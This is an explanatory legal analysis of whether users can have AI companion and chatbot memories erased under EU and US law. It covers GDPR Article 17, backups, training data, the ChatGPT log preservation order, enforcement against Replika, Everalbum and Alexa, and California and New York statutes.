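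An erasure request about one subject may also extend to related records, such as the leave request and the cot refund. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the Court held that publishing the name of an official's partner involved sensitive data, because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy were health data, even though the customer might have been buying for someone else. By that reasoning, a request to cancel leave and return a cot could also be health data, and Mara's withdrawal of consent for health data would then cover it. A company could object that almost any purchase reveals something about health, and that finding such clues would require it to draw new conclusions about her body. The Court has not had to decide how much a company must search in such cases.

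Mara can get around the problem by naming the items herself, but she needs a list to do that. Article 15 gives her the right to a copy of the data about her, and the EDPB considers it good practice to let people request this copy first so that they know what an erasure would remove.

Backups are the weak point of erasure in practice. The EDPB accepts that companies may have good reason not to alter a backup, since backups protect everyone's data after an attack. A company that leaves the data there should keep track of erasure requests and carry them out again on any system it restores. The EDPB says it may issue further guidance on how long deleted data may stay in a backup before the delay becomes "undue".

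### Facts about Ana, and companions without a company

The GDPR didn't apply to Mara when she told the companion about her friend Ana's fertility treatment, because it exempts purely personal or household activity. The exemption doesn't cover the company that stores what Mara said, so Ana is a data subject with the same right to erasure as Mara.

Ana would find that right hard to use. Even if she learned of the record, the company might know her only as "Ana, Mara's friend", and Article 11 releases a company from such requests when it can't identify the person, unless she supplies enough information for it to do so. Ana would have to name Mara, and the company could then hardly confirm what it held without revealing part of a private conversation. If it erased the fact, it would be editing Mara's record of her own life. Under *Nowak*, one sentence can be the personal data of two people, since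 the examiner's comments also related to the examiner, but the judgment doesn't cover what happens when the two disagree about keeping it.

If Mara's companion runs entirely on her phone and the developer never receives the data, she is the only person processing them, and she does so for her own purposes. She can delete files without anyone's permission, but she has nobody to send an erasure request to and no legal claim if the software hides copies from her.

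A developer that designs its software to collect certain facts might still be a controller, even if it never sees them. In a 2018 case about Jehovah's Witnesses who took notes on the people they visited, the Court held that the religious community shared responsibility for the notes, even though it might never see them, because it organised and encouraged the preaching. The comparison is imperfect, since the community had its own purpose for the notes and a developer that only sells a program has no such purpose for the data. Once the app sends anything to the developer, such as a nightly backup, the developer is processing that copy and the ordinary rules apply to it.

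### Chats used in training

Regulators disagree about whether the GDPR applies to what a trained model has learned from people's chats. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. In an opinion that December, the EDPB said that anonymity must be judged separately for each model, and that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting someone's data from it, or of obtaining that data through ordinary questions, is insignificant.

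The EDPB's approach might still help Mara, but someone would have to show that the model could reveal a remark she made once, which would be hard. Under the opinion, regulators may order a company that trained on data unlawfully to erase the dataset or even the model. They would have to consider whether that was proportionate, and one user's message is unlikely to justify erasing a model that millions of people use.

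The rules may soon become easier for developers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their position on it. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, which would not always have covered data that could identify someone. That definition might have permanently exempted embeddings held by contractors from the law. The Council accepted new provisions on using personal data, including some sensitive data, to train AI.

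The privacy campaign group noyb objects to one of these, Article 88bis. In *AI* (2026), it reads the article as a presumption that AI companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data, including old chats, without asking for consent. It adds that the safeguards the article mentions, such as the Article 21 right to object, already exist. Its claim that companies could use people's data with "virtually no restrictions" is somewhat overstated, because someone who objects successfully can still demand erasure. But if the law presumed that training was legitimate, Mara would find it harder to argue that it had been unlawful, and she would have to object before a training run began.

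None of this is law yet. White reports that negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) still described the changes as proposals in mid-November. It covers a trade-union institute's study that concludes the package would weaken workers' data rights. The Commission's original text would have let companies refuse access requests made for reasons other than data protection. Depending on how regulators read it, that could also hamper research such as Dash and colleagues' work, which relies on donated chat histories.

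### When a company may refuse or delay

Even where a ground for erasure exists, Article 17 allows a company to keep data it needs for any of five purposes: freedom of expression and information; a legal obligation or public task; public health; archiving, research or statistics; and legal claims. National law can add exceptions. An Irish statute, for example, restricts the right further for important public interests, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. The Irish regulator's jurisdiction matters because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

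Safety and fraud prevention are not on the list, although companies often give them as reasons for keeping deleted chats for a while. A company has to argue instead that it still needs the data for one of those purposes and has another legal ground, usually its legitimate interests. The GDPR's preamble recognises preventing fraud as such an interest, which would justify keeping payment records or the details of an account used for a scam, but hardly a conversation about a miscarriage. Keeping health data also requires meeting one of the conditions in Article 9, which do not include a company's legitimate interests. A company therefore needs a firmer basis than companies usually state to keep a chat like Mara's for safety reasons. Keeping the chat briefly may still be defensible as the time needed to erase it, since the law allows a month.

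#### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A lawsuit can stop deletion. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they suspected that users who had used ChatGPT to reproduce articles were more likely to delete their chats. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" output logs it would otherwise have deleted. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the court refused within days to reconsider or narrow the order.

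Millions of people who deleted chats that summer therefore did not have them erased. OpenAI could not have complied with both the order and a European user's erasure request. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so an American court order doesn't qualify. The exception for legal claims might apply, but OpenAI would have had to show that it needed that user's chats for the case.

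OpenAI and the news outlets agreed to end its duty to keep newly deleted chats, which stopped on 26 September. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York made the agreement binding on 9 October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI would keep the data it already held, except anything from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and would continue to preserve the output of certain accounts agreed between the parties. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) describes the remaining material as a specific set of data from April to September 2025.

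Whether a chat deleted that June was erased therefore depended on where the user lived. By October, a German who had deleted a ChatGPT conversation about a pregnancy was better protected than a Californian who had done the same.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A company in this position risks penalties in one country for erasing chats and in another for keeping them, which gives it a reason to store less. The litigation that justified keeping the 2025 chats was still going in November, when Rijo (2026) wrote in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the parties were waiting for a ruling that could decide the case.

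#### Children and their parents

In the EU, children hold the right to erasure themselves and keep it as adults, so someone who agreed to hand over data at 14 can later demand its removal without giving a further reason. Similarly, the Finnish authority decided that a person could have posts removed from an internet forum because they were underage when they wrote them.

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act lets the parents of a child under 13 review what a service has collected, refuse further collection and have the data deleted. A child who wants a companion to forget something may have to ask a parent, and so reveal it. The parent can also delete a record that the child wanted to keep. The Act gives parents no such rights once the child turns 13, and their control over what a companion remembers about a teenager depends on the settings the company offers.

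### What regulators found in 2025

The EDPB made erasure the subject of its coordinated enforcement for 2025 because it is one of the rights people use most and complain about most. Thirty-two authorities took part, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations, while 23 began by gathering facts. The EDPB rated overall compliance as "average" and identified seven recurring problems.

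| Problem | What the authorities saw |
|---|---|
| No proper procedure | 17 authorities raised it, and some organisations couldn't find all the data they held |
| Too little training | Staff failed to recognise requests |
| Poor information for the public | 13 authorities raised it |
| Misused exceptions | Some organisations applied them automatically, without looking at the case |
| Unclear retention periods | One organisation applied its longest period to everything |
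| Backups | Half the authorities were concerned, and many organisations left backups out by default |
| Weak anonymisation | Some only masked part of the data and counted that as deletion |

Some organisations thought that letting people close an account satisfied the right to erasure, even though they kept the data in their own systems. One believed the right didn't cover emails. The European Data Protection Board recommends that organisations map where they store personal data, verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. An app that records which messages its memories came from would be well placed to do this.

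The survey is limited as evidence about AI because the report contains no findings on assistants or companions. An organisation that overlooks its backups is unlikely to have thought about embeddings, but that is an inference. The survey also covered organisations of every size and sector, each authority chose whom to ask, and respondents described their own practices.

One authority found that in most of its complaint cases the organisation had been right to refuse. Where organisations were at fault, the fines could be far below the legal maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Dutch authority fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring requests, and a Finnish parking company had to pay €70,000, partly for failing to delete data it no longer needed.

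### Enforcement against companions and assistants

The best-known action against a companion app concerned Replika. In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered its American maker, Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had not identified a legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy notice, and had no effective way of checking users' ages. It opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

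The Italian regulator's decision on Replika did not find a violation of the right to erasure. It could still help users who want their data erased, because it found that Replika had processed data without a legal basis, and unlawful processing is one of the six grounds for erasure. An Italian user who confided in Replika before the ban could cite that finding instead of proving that the processing was unlawful.

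American regulators have gone further on derived data, though in cases about other products. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Everalbum, a photo app that had promised to delete the pictures of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them. The settlement required it to delete those photos, the face embeddings it had made from users' pictures without their express consent, and the models it had developed with them. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over its voice assistant, Alexa. According to the FTC, when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's recordings, it left transcripts of what the children said in some of its databases. Those transcripts are derived memories, so Amazon's failure is the same as that of an app that deletes Mara's message but keeps "Due in September".

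Both cases rested on particular facts, a broken promise in one and children's data in the other, and both ended in settlements that don't bind other companies. In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor AI companions and what they do with personal information from conversations. The order did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

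### California and New York

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is the best-known American counterpart to Article 17. It applies only to companies above a certain size, so it may not cover a small companion start-up. A company has 45 days to respond to a deletion request and can extend that once by another 45. State regulations let it leave data in a backup until it restores the backup or uses it for a commercial purpose, a clearer and more lenient rule than Europe's.

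Whether the right to erasure covers derived memories depends heavily on its wording. Under Article 17, Mara can demand the erasure of data "concerning" her, whoever produced them, whereas a Californian can demand the deletion of personal information that the business has collected *from* the consumer. Mara's messages would fall within the California right. The memory "Due in September" probably would too, since it only repeats what she wrote. But if the companion concluded from her late-night messages that she was depressed, the company arguably didn't collect that from her, and could delete the messages but keep the conclusion.

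Loomba and Leong point out that the CCPA's definition of personal information expressly includes inferences used to profile a consumer, so the definition doesn't cause the gap. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that companies must disclose such inferences to people who ask what is held about them. Californians can therefore see inferences that they may have no right to have deleted. Since 2025, the definition has also covered information in abstract formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it, which makes embeddings difficult to exclude.

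Mara has a few ways around this. Her right to correct covers any inaccurate information the company maintains about her, wherever it came from, and the regulations sometimes let the company delete a disputed item instead of correcting it. This would cover "Mara plans to quit her job", which is wrong, but not an accurate guess that she was depressed. For that, she could argue that the company was keeping the inference longer than its purpose required, which the CCPA forbids, or use her right to limit what the company does with sensitive information such as health data. Neither option gives her a right to have the inference deleted.

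The exceptions are also broader than Europe's. A Californian company may keep data for security, for fixing faults and for internal uses that match what the customer would reasonably expect. A company whose companion is designed to remember could claim that its users expect it to keep their data, though the claim would be weak against someone who had just asked the companion to forget.

California and New York have each passed a law on companion chatbots, but neither law, as enacted in 2025, gives users a right to delete anything. New York's, which took effect that November, requires companions to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's, in force since January 2026, has similar rules, adds protections for minors, and lets people sue if they have been harmed. A separate New York law on children's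 data requires companies to delete some information about minors, but adults in the state have no general right to deletion like the one Californians have.

New York's and California's companion laws both treat memory as part of what defines an AI companion. New York's definition includes retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, and California's refers to sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. Neither law has a rule about what happens when a user wants that memory deleted.
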